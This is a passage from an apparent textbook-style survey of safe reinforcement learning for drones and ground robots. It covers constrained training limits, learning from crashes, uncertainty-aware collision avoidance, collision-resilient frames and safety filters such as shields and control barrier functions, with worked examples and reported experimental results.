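The main objection to limits on crashes is that they usually hold only near the end of training, when the drone may already have crashed many times. Achiam and colleagues make this criticism of the Lagrangian method. Tan and colleagues prove that, in their version, however long training has run, some later policy will come within any chosen margin of meeting the limit. The theorem does not guarantee this for every later policy, or for any early one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that physical systems often still need separate safeguards during and after training.

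Even a limit that held from the first flight would restrict only the rate of crashes, so an operator who can accept losing five drones in 10,000 training flights needs a limit of 0.05% of flights.

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated test environments, to measure safety during and after training. Ground robots in 18 environments had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without entering danger zones or hitting objects. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They compared CPO with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, each with and without a Lagrangian multiplier. The figures below are averages relative to PPO without a limit.

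| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

With a multiplier, the final policies came close to meeting the limit, but during training the robots still took about a quarter as many unsafe steps as robots trained without a limit. The limit itself allowed some of these steps. A run of ten million steps that stayed exactly at the limit would include 250,000 unsafe ones, which is tolerable only if a robot can carry on after an unsafe step, as these could.

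CPO did much worse than in its original tests. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors, but they had also left out the learned failure prediction that gave CPO its safety margin. The Lagrangian methods improved safety but reduced reward. In the environments with a four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier earned essentially none of the reward that unrestricted PPO earned.

Ray and colleagues point to a more basic problem, which is that algorithms that learn only from fresh experience have to keep having accidents to learn about them. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) instead keep past data and train a *safety critic*, a neural network that estimates the probability of failure after each action. They push its estimates up for actions the policy is likely to choose and down for actions in the recorded data. As a result,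 an action that the policy is likely to choose but has rarely tried gets a higher estimated risk than the data alone would suggest.

Before each step, the algorithm draws an action from the policy and checks the critic's estimate. If the estimate is too high, it draws again, up to 100 times, and if every action fails the check, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The threshold is

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \hat V_c)$$

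where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and V̂_c is the average failure rate in the previous batch. The check therefore becomes stricter as failures approach the limit. It is a learned estimate, unlike the methods in a later section that block commands using a model of the vehicle.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the critic on five simulated tasks, none with a drone: two robots crossing a maze with traps, two versions of an arm pushing a block, and a four-legged robot learning to walk. With a 3% limit, failures during training fell by up to half compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. With a limit of zero, there were still "quite a few failures" because the critic was inaccurate at first. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes.

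They also prove that if the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of training steps, total failures grow at most in proportion to √t. A hundred times as much training raises the bound on failures tenfold. The bound cannot be zero, because the critic learns from a signal that appears only when the robot fails. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) also calls early violations inevitable for a learner without prior knowledge, and suggests training on old records of unsafe behavior or in a simulator.

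Changing the limit during training can reduce the damage further. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) adds safety information to the state and adjusts the safety budget as training proceeds. It reports significantly fewer violations during training but notes that the method does not solve every problem of safe exploration.

The ranking of the algorithms also depends on how researchers measure safety. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* measures how long unsafe behavior continues without a break, so lower scores are better. On a simulated point robot, CPO did better than TRPO with a multiplier, the reverse of the Safety Gym result. Between an earlier and a later stage of training, CPO's score fell from 0.57 to 0.35, while the score for TRPO with a multiplier fell from 0.83 to 0.77.

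Two recent drone experiments show that a limit can fail even after training. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated quadrotors had to fly a vertical loop under a three-metre ceiling. The policies trained with penalties or constrained MDPs either strayed far from the loop or flew above the ceiling. In the other experiment, Tan and colleagues set a limit of 0.35 during training, but the finished policy averaged 0.57 on test flights with an obstacle between the start and the target. It entered an obstacle on about 45 of 10,240 flights.

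## Learning from collisions the vehicle can survive

A drone that brushes a wall at walking pace may suffer no damage at all, yet a limit on the number of crashes counts it the same as a wreck. The expected damage from collisions is a product of two factors:

$$\text{expected damage} = P(\text{collision}) \times \text{average damage per collision}$$

The penalties and limits described so far mainly reduce the first factor. A designer can instead accept collisions, learn from them, and limit the damage from each one.

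The second factor depends heavily on speed, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. If damage is proportional to energy, a drone that hits something on 5% of its flights at 2 metres per second suffers a fifth as much damage per flight as one that hits something on 1% of its flights at 10 metres per second. The slower drone also collects five times as many examples of collisions to learn from. Real damage is less regular, since a plastic hull flexes harmlessly up to some speed and cracks above it, which favours learning from slow collisions. But the approach suits repairable damage much better than harm to third parties, since a spinning propeller can cut somebody however slowly the drone is moving.

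### 11,500 crashes indoors

In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) deliberately crashed a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a hobby quadrotor with a hull that protects its rotors. It collided 11,500 times in more than 40 hours of flight across 20 indoor settings, or nearly 290 times an hour. The randomly exploring drone in the first section crashed 1.8 times an hour, so it would have needed about 6,400 hours to reach 11,500 collisions.

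The drone gathered its data in a simple loop:

1. It takes off and picks a random direction.
2. It flies in a straight line until it hits something, and its accelerometer records the moment of impact.
3. It returns to its starting point and picks another direction.
4. It repeats this until it cannot recover from a collision.

The built-in motion sensors were too inaccurate for the return flight, so the team added a second camera and a program that tracks position from images. They chose directions at random because a human pilot would decide what to hit by intuition, which would bias the data. After training a first policy on these flights, they let it fly the drone and recorded more collisions where it failed.

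The labels required no human judgement. Every recorded flight ended at an obstacle, so Gandhi and colleagues labelled the images from the first few moments as safe for flying straight ahead, labelled those from the last few moments as unsafe, and discarded the rest. They then took a neural network already trained to recognise objects in photographs and trained it to sort new images into the two classes.

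In flight, the network separately rates how clear the whole camera image, its left part and its right part are. If the rating for the whole image is above a threshold, the drone flies forward and curves towards the side with the higher rating. Otherwise it stops and turns towards that side until the network rates the way ahead as clear.

This is *self-supervised classification*, in which the labels come from the drone's own sensors, and not full reinforcement learning. The network doesn't maximize a reward or predict how a turn now will affect the flight ten seconds later. A hand-written rule converts its ratings into steering. The drone collects the data by trial and error, but the network is trained much like one that separates photographs of cats from photographs of dogs.

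### How far the drone flew

Gandhi and colleagues tested the result in six indoor settings, with five flights per method in each. One rival method steered with a network that predicts depth from a single image, and another flew straight in the best available direction. Human pilots flew with a joystick and saw only the drone's camera image. A flight ended when the drone collided or began spinning on the spot, and the table gives the average distance flown in metres.

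| Setting | Straight line | Depth prediction | Trained on crashes | Human pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass door | 3.3 | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor | 6.2 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Building entrance | 2.7 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Corridors with right-angle turns | 4.2 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |
| Narrow hallway | 6.2 | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Narrow hallway with chairs | 2.7 | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |

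The crash-trained drone flew between 1.9 and 9 times as far as the one using depth prediction, with its largest relative lead at the glass door. Depth prediction tends to overestimate the distance to glass, while the crash data included collisions with windows. Familiarity with the setting probably doesn't explain the lead at the glass door, because the office floor and the entrance also appeared in the training data, and the drone's lead in those two places was no larger than in most of the other settings.

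The drone flew better than the human pilots in both hallways but worse in the other four settings. With five flights each, the smaller differences could be due to chance. Even after 11,500 collisions, the drone's average flight in the corridors with right-angle turns covered only 22 metres, which is acceptable only if the drone can survive the next collision too.

### Why the costs do not carry over

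Gandhi and colleagues call the cost of a catastrophic failure negligible because the hulls are cheap and easy to replace. Their drone also flew slowly in the tests, averaging about half a metre per second (distance divided by flight time).

Learning from collisions would be more expensive and dangerous with a larger aircraft. If only one collision in a hundred wrecked an $85,000 police drone, 11,500 collisions would destroy 115 drones and cost about $9.8 million. Flying slowly would help less outdoors than indoors, because a collision at height can end in a fall. A 7.2 kg drone that touches a wall at one metre per second has 3.6 joules of kinetic energy. If the contact breaks a propeller 30 metres above the ground, the fall releases about 2,100 joules, and the drone could hit someone below. The drone also has to fly back to its starting point after each collision, which would be harder in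 wind.

### Slowing down where the model is unsure

A drone without a protective hull can limit collision damage by flying slowly wherever it might hit something. To do this, it must estimate how likely a collision is, including in places it has never seen. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which the vehicle starts slowly and speeds up as its estimate becomes more certain.

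Kahn and colleagues' model takes a small camera image and a planned sequence of velocity commands and predicts whether the robot will collide within the next second or so. A single neural network can make a confident prediction about a scene unlike any in its training data, so they train an *ensemble* of networks, each on a different random sample of the recorded flights. They also use *dropout*, which switches off a random part of a network each time it makes a prediction. The predictions tend to differ more in situations where the robot has less data.

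Each prediction is a raw score, with high values for a likely collision. If μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation, the cautious estimate of the collision probability is

$$\tilde P = L(\mu + \lambda\sigma), \qquad L(y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-y}}$$

The function L converts any score into a probability, and λ is a caution weight that the user chooses. Kahn and colleagues add the uncertainty before the conversion because L flattens out near 0 and 1. Measuring it afterward would hide disagreement between the networks, since very different negative scores can all give probabilities close to zero.

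The robot then picks the commands with the lowest total cost:

$$\text{cost} = \text{task cost} + \tilde P \cdot k\,v^2$$

where *v* is the speed and *k* sets the importance of collisions relative to the task. Flying at half the speed cuts the collision cost to a quarter.

Suppose the average score is −3 and the standard deviation is 2. To see the effect on speed, let *k* be 5 and let the task cost be (1.6 − v)², which makes 1.6 metres per second the ideal speed for the task. If the collision estimate P̃ is the same at every speed, the total cost is lowest at a speed of 1.6/(1 + 5P̃).

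| Caution weight λ | Score after adding uncertainty | Collision estimate | Cheapest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | 1.29 m/s |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 0.68 m/s |
| 2 | +1 | 73% | 0.34 m/s |

At a caution weight of 2, the drone would hit an obstacle with about a fourteenth of the energy it would have at a weight of 0. As the drone gathers data, the networks' outputs become more similar. If their standard deviation falls to 0.2 and their average stays at −3, the estimated collision probability at a weight of 2 drops to 7% and the optimal speed rises to 1.19 metres per second.

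Kahn and colleagues' robot may slow down and still take an unfamiliar action that Bharadhwaj and colleagues' safety critic would reject as too risky.

### Results on a quadrotor and a toy car

A simulated quadrotor had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 metres per second. With a caution weight of zero, it approached that speed but had fast collisions during training. Higher weights made the collisions slower, but the drone took longer to learn, and at the highest weights it never reached the target speed.

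Kahn and colleagues also checked whether the drone was merely flying more slowly everywhere. They replaced the uncertainty with a constant, which raises the collision estimate in familiar and unfamiliar places alike. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and worsened performance. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but the drone performed very poorly. Increasing *k* without accounting for uncertainty did not make training safer, probably because the expected penalty stays small when the model wrongly estimates the risk as near zero, even if the penalty for a collision is large.

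The real quadrotor was a Parrot Bebop 2 that had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 metres per second, using only its camera to detect it. Each experiment began with six demonstration flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. The drone then went through five rounds of flying and retraining, and the team repeated the experiment five times for each setting. With a caution weight of 2, the drone collided far less often than with a weight of zero, especially at higher speeds, but it took longer to approach the target speed and ended with worse performance.

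A human pilot intervened whenever a crash was imminent, and the algorithm recorded each intervention as a collision. This protected the drone, but some of the recorded collisions never happened, and their number depends partly on the pilot's judgement. The experiment therefore shows that the method made dangerous approaches rarer and slower, but not that the drone could have survived training without the pilot.

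In a separate test, Kahn and colleagues let a small remote-controlled car collide at full speed, with switches on its front to detect impacts. Over about 15 minutes of driving per experiment, the version with a caution weight of 1 had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than the version with a weight of zero. Both versions ended up avoiding collisions on almost 70% of runs. The team ran each version only twice, so the 13% difference is weak evidence.

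### Wrong estimates and lasting caution

The method fails if the networks agree on a wrong answer. If all of them have learned that a bright, evenly lit area is open space, they may give a glass door a low score with little disagreement, and the drone will fly quickly toward it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that overly optimistic estimates could lead to catastrophic failures. They also note that dropout underestimates uncertainty and that small ensembles often measure it inaccurately. Their simulations used 50 networks, but the real robots could run only five and still make decisions quickly enough to steer.

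Gaussian processes, covered in a later section, provide explicit confidence bounds, but Kahn and colleagues wanted to learn directly from camera images and thought that required neural networks.

If its estimates are too pessimistic, a drone may stay cautious. It flies slowly because it has no data on fast flight, and it can't collect that data without flying fast. Kahn and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the Bebop's weaker final performance. Another possible explanation is that their method can settle on a mediocre strategy because it does not actively look for better ones. They propose combining it with exploration that is optimistic but still cautious. Trying higher speeds is also less risky for a drone that can survive faster collisions.

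### Airframes that absorb the impact

Engineers can make a drone survive collisions in several ways, but all have drawbacks. IEEE Spectrum's *This Hard-to-Destroy Drone Goes From Rigid to Flexible When It Crashes* (2017) explains that rigid propeller guards protect people better than they protect the drone. Flexible joints absorb the shock but make the drone unstable in flight. A cage around the whole aircraft works well but can increase the drone's size by 60% or more, so the drone hits things more often, and the extra weight reduces its range and payload. In the product at the start of this section, a cage lowers the damage per collision but raises the probability of a collision.

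The article describes a compromise from the Swiss university EPFL, a frame held together by magnets. The frame is rigid in flight and comes apart on impact, then elastic bands pull it back into place. EPFL's *Insect-Inspired Mechanical Resilience for Multicopters* reports that researchers dropped the drone more than 50 times without permanent damage. The drops were from two metres, so the drone landed at about 6 metres per second.

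*Bioinspired Soft Quadrotors Jointly Unlock Agility, Squeezability, and Collision Resilience* (Girardi, Maquignaz and Mintchev, 2025) describes FlexiQuad, a quadrotor from ETH Zurich that replaces the usual rigid cross-shaped frame with a ring of thin fibreglass strips. The 405-gram prototype has no central body, so its motors, batteries and electronics sit around the ring. The ring is soft when pushed from the side but about 2.2 times stiffer in the direction of the rotors' thrust. In a head-on collision it flattens and springs back, so the impact lasts about ten times as long as it would with a rigid frame.

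The prototype survived frontal collisions at 3 and 4.5 metres per second without damage. In 2026, New Atlas' *Flexy Swiss drone survives head-on collisions with flair* reported that the drone kept flying after test collisions at up to about 25 km/h (7 metres per second), and that it could withstand collisions at up to 18 km/h without any damage. According to The Brighter Side of News' *ETH Zurich’s new FlexiQuad drone can survive collisions*, Girardi said that the space available to accelerate was the main limit on the test speed. The same article reports that the frame materials cost less than 15 Swiss francs.

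A tougher frame would let Kahn and colleagues' method use a smaller collision weight. If *k* fell from 5 to 1 in the earlier example, the drone with a caution weight of 2 would fly at 0.92 metres per second instead of 0.34. But Girardi and colleagues modelled only drones from 20 grams to 3 kg, so their results do not cover the 7.2 kg police drone. They also found that the best stiffness increases with impact speed. A frame too soft for the speed folds up completely, and the rigid parts then hit the obstacle one after another.

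### Slow crashes and fast ones

A drone trained on slow collisions may not learn to avoid obstacles at high speed. If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 cm to stop from one metre per second, but 2.5 metres to stop from five. An image taken one metre from a wall should therefore be labelled "safe" at the lower speed and "too late" at the higher one. Gandhi and colleagues' network receives only the image, so its labels are valid only near the speeds at which the drone collected them. Kahn and colleagues' model also receives the planned velocities, but it still has to extrapolate to higher speeds if all its training collisions were slow.

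Later work with FlexiQuad shows that slow crashes can also be a poor guide to whether a drone will recover from faster ones. In *REFLEX*, Hermeler, Girardi and colleagues (2026) flew a 371-gram version into a wall under the standard PX4 autopilot. The autopilot regained control after 10 of 15 collisions at about 3 metres per second, but after only 1 of 14 at about 5 metres per second, although the frame is built to survive impacts at the higher speed.

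The cause was the software that estimates the drone's velocity. It rejects measurements that differ too much from its own prediction, which normally protects it from sensor glitches. Hitting a wall reverses the drone's velocity within tens of milliseconds, so the software rejected correct measurements. The rejection threshold is fixed, so faster impacts, which change the velocity more, are more likely to exceed it. In one of the faster collisions, the drone bounced back at more than 4 metres per second while its estimated velocity stayed near zero.

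Hermeler and colleagues solved most of this problem with REFLEX, a learned policy that takes over at impact. It levels the drone using acceleration, rotation and the direction of gravity, which all remain usable after a brief disturbance. It receives no position or velocity estimates. After 0.3 seconds the system resets the velocity estimate, and returns control to the normal autopilot once the drone is steady and the new estimate passes a check.

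Hermeler and colleagues trained the policy in simulation but did not simulate the collisions. Instead, they flew the real drone into obstacles 47 times and recorded its motion shortly after each impact, which gave them 1,306 starting states. Most of the simulated training flights began from one of these states. This took far fewer crashes than the thousands Gandhi and colleagues needed, because the team only had to sample how one drone bounces off a wall, not how different rooms look.

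| Collision speed | Recoveries with standard autopilot | Recoveries with REFLEX |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 m/s | 10 of 15 | 9 of 11 |
| About 5 m/s | 1 of 14 | 19 of 22 |

Fifteen of the REFLEX recoveries at the higher speed were consecutive, in a single flight. The drone also recovered from both collisions tested at about 6 metres per second, but two trials are too few to judge reliability. The team did not compare the learned policy with a conventional recovery controller that resets the velocity estimate in the same way, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from learning.

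The conditions were also favourable. The drone hit a flat wall almost head-on, a motion-capture system measured its position and velocity, and an external signal turned on REFLEX just after first contact. The team kept the drone's forward tilt below 15 degrees because it had tended to flip over on impact when tilted more than 20 degrees. Quadrotors tilt forward to accelerate, so an accidental collision during hard acceleration could well be harder to recover from.

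All three REFLEX failures at 5 metres per second happened after the normal autopilot had resumed control, and each involved a wrong velocity estimate. In one case the autopilot flew the drone back towards the wall. At a rate of 3 failures in 22, a training run with 11,500 such collisions would include almost 1,600 failed recoveries.

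## Blocking unsafe commands before they reach the motors

Penalties and cost limits make dangerous commands less likely but do not stop a policy from issuing one. A component between the policy and the motors can check every command and replace the dangerous ones. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' safety critic does this with a learned estimate of risk, which was inaccurate early in training. The methods in this section instead calculate the danger from a model of the vehicle, so they can work from the first flight if the model is accurate.

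### The last moment to brake

Checking whether a command causes an immediate collision is not enough, because a falling drone can be well above the ground and already too fast to stop. Let *z* be its height, *v* its downward speed and *a* its net braking, which is the deceleration at full thrust after subtracting gravity. Stopping takes a distance of v²/(2a), so

$$h = z - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

is the height that would be left after full braking. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which some available sequence of actions still avoids a crash. For this drone, those are the states in which *h* is zero or more.

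Suppose the rotors can lift twice the drone's weight, which makes *a* 9.81 m/s². At a height of 8 metres and a descent speed of 10 metres per second, the drone needs 5.1 metres to stop, so *h* is 2.9 metres. At 13 metres per second it needs 8.6 metres, so *h* is −0.6 metres and no command can prevent a crash. The highest recoverable speed at that height is about 12.5 metres per second.

Delay shrinks the recoverable set. If the drone falls at a steady 10 metres per second for 0.2 seconds before it starts to brake, it loses 2 metres of height and *h* drops to 0.9. If its rotors produce no thrust during those 0.2 seconds, it also speeds up to 12 metres per second, and *h* drops to −1.5. This delay is realistic because the Crazyflie's motors take even longer to reach full speed from rest.

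### Dangerous cells on a grid

A *shield* applies the same idea to a discrete model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the example of a drone that delivers a package on a grid, moving one cell at a time. Cells 5A and 5B contain buildings, and a southwest wind can push the drone diagonally off course. If it flies north from cell 4A, it may reach 4B or hit the building in 5B.

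To get an absolute guarantee, the designer ignores how likely each gust is and treats the wind as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome. A computer then works backwards from the crashes:

1. It marks every crash cell as dangerous.
2. It adds every cell from which the wind can force the drone into a marked cell, whichever action the drone takes.
3. It repeats the second step until no new cells turn up.

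Cell 4A joins the list in the first round because, of the two moves considered there, flying east leads into a building with or without wind, and flying north lets the wind push the drone into 5B. The cells that remain unmarked form the recoverable set. Each of them offers at least one action that leads to another unmarked cell whatever the wind does, and the shield permits only such actions.

The computing time grows linearly with the size of the map. Moldovan and Abbeel's problem was NP-hard because their vehicle did not know which of many possible worlds it was in. A shield's designer assumes a known map, which makes the calculation easy, but the result then depends on that map.

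The shield can act before or after the policy chooses. In *pre-shielding*, it gives the policy a list of permitted actions. In *post-shielding*, the policy chooses freely and the shield overwrites an unsafe choice. Post-shielding is easier to add to existing software, but it can lead the learner to credit rewards to the wrong actions. Suppose the policy picks *east*, towards the building, and the shield sends the drone west. If the learner credits the resulting reward to *east*, it learns to favor flying towards the building.

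*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the action the drone carried out. For on-policy algorithms, which need data from their own current policy, *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) instead recommends recording the action the policy proposed, so that the learner treats the blocking component as part of the environment. Off-policy algorithms can use either action. A penalty for each correction, described below, keeps the learner from treating blocked actions as harmless.

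### A risk limit that starts afresh at every step

The worst-case approach stops being useful if a sensor can fail at any moment or another aircraft can behave erratically, because every cell may then count as dangerous. A *probabilistic shield* permits an action if the drone's chance of crashing within the next *H* steps is at most ε, assuming it behaves as safely as possible after that action. *H* must be finite, such as the length of the mission, because even a tiny constant risk per step makes a crash certain in the long run.

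Suppose the wind diverts the drone with a probability of 5%. From cell 4A, flying east means a certain crash. Flying north has a crash probability of

$$0.05 + 0.95\,x_{4B}$$

where x₄B is the lowest crash risk that the drone can achieve from cell 4B in the remaining steps. The total is at least 5%. With a limit of 3%, the shield has no permitted action in 4A and must keep the drone from getting there. With a limit of 5%, it permits the move north only if 4B carries no further risk.

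The rule assesses each action as if the drone would take no further risks, so the total risk can exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 10% over four steps and a shortcut carries an 8% risk each time the drone uses it. The shield permits the first shortcut because the drone could fly safely from then on. If the drone survives, the calculation starts again and the shield permits the second. A drone that takes the shortcut at all four steps has a 28% chance of crashing. Moldovan and Abbeel's safety level has a similar weakness because it applies to each new plan separately.

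A shield could keep a record of the risks already taken and refuse the second shortcut. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes this as hard to compute and conservative, since the drone loses options because of dangers it has already survived. Forbidding the shortcut altogether works here, but in other environments it can leave the drone with no permitted action. The overview therefore keeps the simple rule despite its flaw. An operator who needs a particular crash rate can't infer it from the shield's threshold and has to measure it or set a separate limit.

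### Two simulated deliveries

The overview's first demonstration involves a second drone, which the shield's designers assume is trying to cause a collision. Over five training runs, the shielded learner never broke the safety rule and learned the delivery in a fraction of the time the unshielded one needed. The shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone.

In the second demonstration, wind displaced the drone with a probability of 5%, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. Without a shield, the drone learned to fly the shortest and narrowest route past the buildings. With a risk limit of 3% or 5%, it still flew between them but kept a little more distance. With a limit of zero, it flew all the way round them. Lower limits led to fewer crashes during training, but the drone learned faster and earned higher rewards with a limit of 3% or 5% than with a limit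 of zero or no shield.

These are small grids, and the simulated wind matches the wind in the shield's model. The results show that blocking actions need not slow learning, but they provide no evidence about a real drone in real wind.

### The smallest correction

A quadrotor's motion takes twelve numbers to describe: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation. Dividing each into only 20 steps gives about 4 quadrillion states. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best current methods handle billions. For continuous motion, engineers therefore use a *safety filter*, which changes a command as little as possible to keep the vehicle in the recoverable set. (Some projects call these shields too, including NavRL, which a later section covers.)

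Many filters rely on a *control barrier function*, a function *h* of the state that is positive where the vehicle is safe and zero at the edge. The filter accepts a command only if

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never drops below zero.

The leftover height of the falling drone can serve as a barrier function. If *u* is the drone's upward acceleration, *h* changes at a rate of v(u/a − 1), and the condition becomes

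$$u \ge a\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\right)$$

For the drone at 8 metres and 10 metres per second, the choice of α makes a large difference:

| α (per second) | Lowest permitted upward acceleration | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 m/s² | The drone has to brake hard |
| 2 | 4.1 m/s² | It has to brake moderately |
| 5 | −4.4 m/s² | It may still speed up |

At the edge of the recoverable set, where *h* is zero, the drone must brake fully whatever the value of α. Inside the set, the condition never requires more braking than the drone can produce, because *h* accounts for the drone's limited thrust.

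The filter then solves a small optimisation problem for each command:

$$\min_u \; \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition and the limits on } u$$

With α at 1, the filter leaves a policy's command for 8 m/s² of upward acceleration unchanged but raises a command of zero to 7.0 m/s². Naeem and Haque's filter, which they combined with potential-based shaping, corrects velocity commands in the same way.

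Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, writes out the method for a quadrotor that flies past round obstacles at constant altitude. The barrier function is h = ρ² − R², where ρ is the distance to the obstacle's centre and *R* its radius plus the drone's radius and a 45 cm margin. This function depends only on position, which acceleration affects only indirectly, so the condition includes a second derivative:

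$$\ddot h + 4\dot h + 4h \ge 0$$

Suppose *R* is 1.85 metres, as in the single-obstacle test, and the drone flies straight at the obstacle at 2 metres per second. It may keep its speed when it is 2.5 metres from the edge of the protected zone, but at 1.5 metres it has to brake at 2.1 m/s² or more. If only this obstacle matters and the drone can accelerate enough, the smallest correction always points directly away from the obstacle's centre.

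Rahmadiansah simulated a drone with a conventional tracking controller and a planned path that led through the obstacles. Without the filter, the drone stayed within about 5 cm of the path on average and entered the protected zones by up to 1.6 metres. With the filter, it stayed out of the zones and then returned to its path. Its average distance from the path rose to 91 cm with one obstacle and 75 cm with three. The experiment involved no learning, but the filter's calculation is the same whether a conventional controller or a neural network produces the command.

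The guarantee depends on how quickly the drone can accelerate. When Rahmadiansah cut the acceleration limit from 2.5 to 0.5 m/s² in the test with three obstacles, the filter found no acceptable command at 352 of about 2,200 time steps, and the drone went 1.4 metres into a protected zone. A limit of 0.75 m/s² was enough to prevent this.

A filter can also fail to find an acceptable command when the drone is still able to stop. Suppose a late sensor reading reveals the obstacle when the drone is 1.5 metres from the protected zone and flying at 2 metres per second. Braking at its limit of 1.5 m/s², the drone could stop in 1.33 metres, but the barrier condition requires 2.1 m/s², so no available command satisfies it. The falling drone's barrier function avoids this problem because *h* includes the braking limit.

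### Allowing for the worst gust

*Reachability analysis* calculates the recoverable set directly. Like the grid calculation, it works backwards from the collisions, assuming the worst disturbance within a stated bound. A supervisor can then pass the policy's commands through unchanged well inside the set and replace them at the edge with the safest available command.

Suppose a downdraught can reduce the falling drone's braking by up to *d*. The leftover height is then

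$$h = z - \frac{v^2}{2(a-d)}$$

At a height of 8 metres and a descent speed of 10 metres per second, *h* is 1.6 metres if *d* is 2 m/s² and −0.6 metres if *d* is 4 m/s². Setting the bound *d* too low lets the drone fall too fast, while setting it too high makes the supervisor interrupt harmless flights.

Flight measurements can help to choose the bound. Akametalu and colleagues (2014) combined reachability with Gaussian processes, models that also estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, group that work with methods that estimate the model's error and predict its worst-case effect several steps ahead. Fisac and colleagues (2019) developed a Bayesian method, which updates its estimates as data come in, to give safety guarantees for robots more generally.

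Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that computing the whole recoverable set can be difficult and slow. They use a *predictive safety filter*, which looks for a single escape plan instead. For every proposed command, the filter searches for a sequence of further commands that stays within all the limits and ends in a small region where a simple controller is known to keep the drone safe. If the filter finds one, it lets the command through. Otherwise it picks the closest command that has an escape plan. This method requires less preparation but more computing in flight.

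### Training with the filter switched on

Unlike Naeem and Haque, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used their filter during training, applying it to every command. They also reduced the reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction and started every episode in a state from which the filter could find an escape plan.

Policies were trained to fly a simulated Crazyflie through a figure of eight in five seconds. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so a policy could not follow the path perfectly without leaving the area. Speed, tilt and rotation were also limited. The filter looked 20 steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds at 50 commands a second. The highest possible return was 250.

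| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

With penalties alone, the drone was outside its limits for at least two-thirds of its training. CPO did not learn the task. The filter removed nearly all the violations. The differences in return with the filter on were small compared with the variation between runs, so safety during training is the clearer benefit.

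The remaining 0.22% occurs because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues deliberately let the filter break a limit slightly, with a penalty, so that it would always return some command. At 50 commands a second, 0.22% is one violation every nine seconds on average. That rate is acceptable if the limits leave some room before the nearest wall, but far too high if every violation means a collision.

Filtering made each training step about five times slower, but the learner needed fewer steps because it spent no time in hopeless situations. Without a correction penalty, a policy can repeatedly push against a limit while the filter corrects it, which produces jerky flight known as *chattering*. Compared with the untreated policy, commands changed less than half as fast with the filter and a penalty weight of 1, and less than a quarter as fast with a weight of 10.

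The team then flew the finished policies on a real Crazyflie, five flights each, through two figures of eight in 15 seconds. The policy trained with the filter and a correction weight of 1 scored 316 out of 375. Policies trained without the filter scored 264 with no violation penalty and 312 with a penalty of 1. All the training took place in a simulator with random variations and sensor noise, where the filtered learners still spent between 2.7% and 11.9% of their training steps outside the limits, compared with 14.3% and 47.7% for the unfiltered ones. The flights show that a policy trained with the filter works on a real drone, but the team did not test the filter on a real drone during training.

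### Choosing among certified controllers

Engineers can avoid having to correct commands by giving the learner only safe options. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026), the policy chooses from a fixed list of conventional controllers, which differ in how strongly they react to errors, instead of commanding the motors itself. In a simulated hovering task, a trained policy, two partly random ones and a completely random one all finished 40 flights without an unsafe state. The completely random policy changed controllers 987 times per flight on average, compared with 27 for the trained one. The choice of controller did affect performance.

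The proof behind this experiment has a gap, because it certifies each controller separately. A certificate works like a bowl in which the tracking error rolls towards the bottom. If every controller has its own bowl, a switch can leave the error higher up the side of the new one, and an unlucky series of switches could raise it again and again. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, close the gap with one bowl for all 81 controllers on their list. The certificate is a function

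$$V(z) = z^{\top} P z$$

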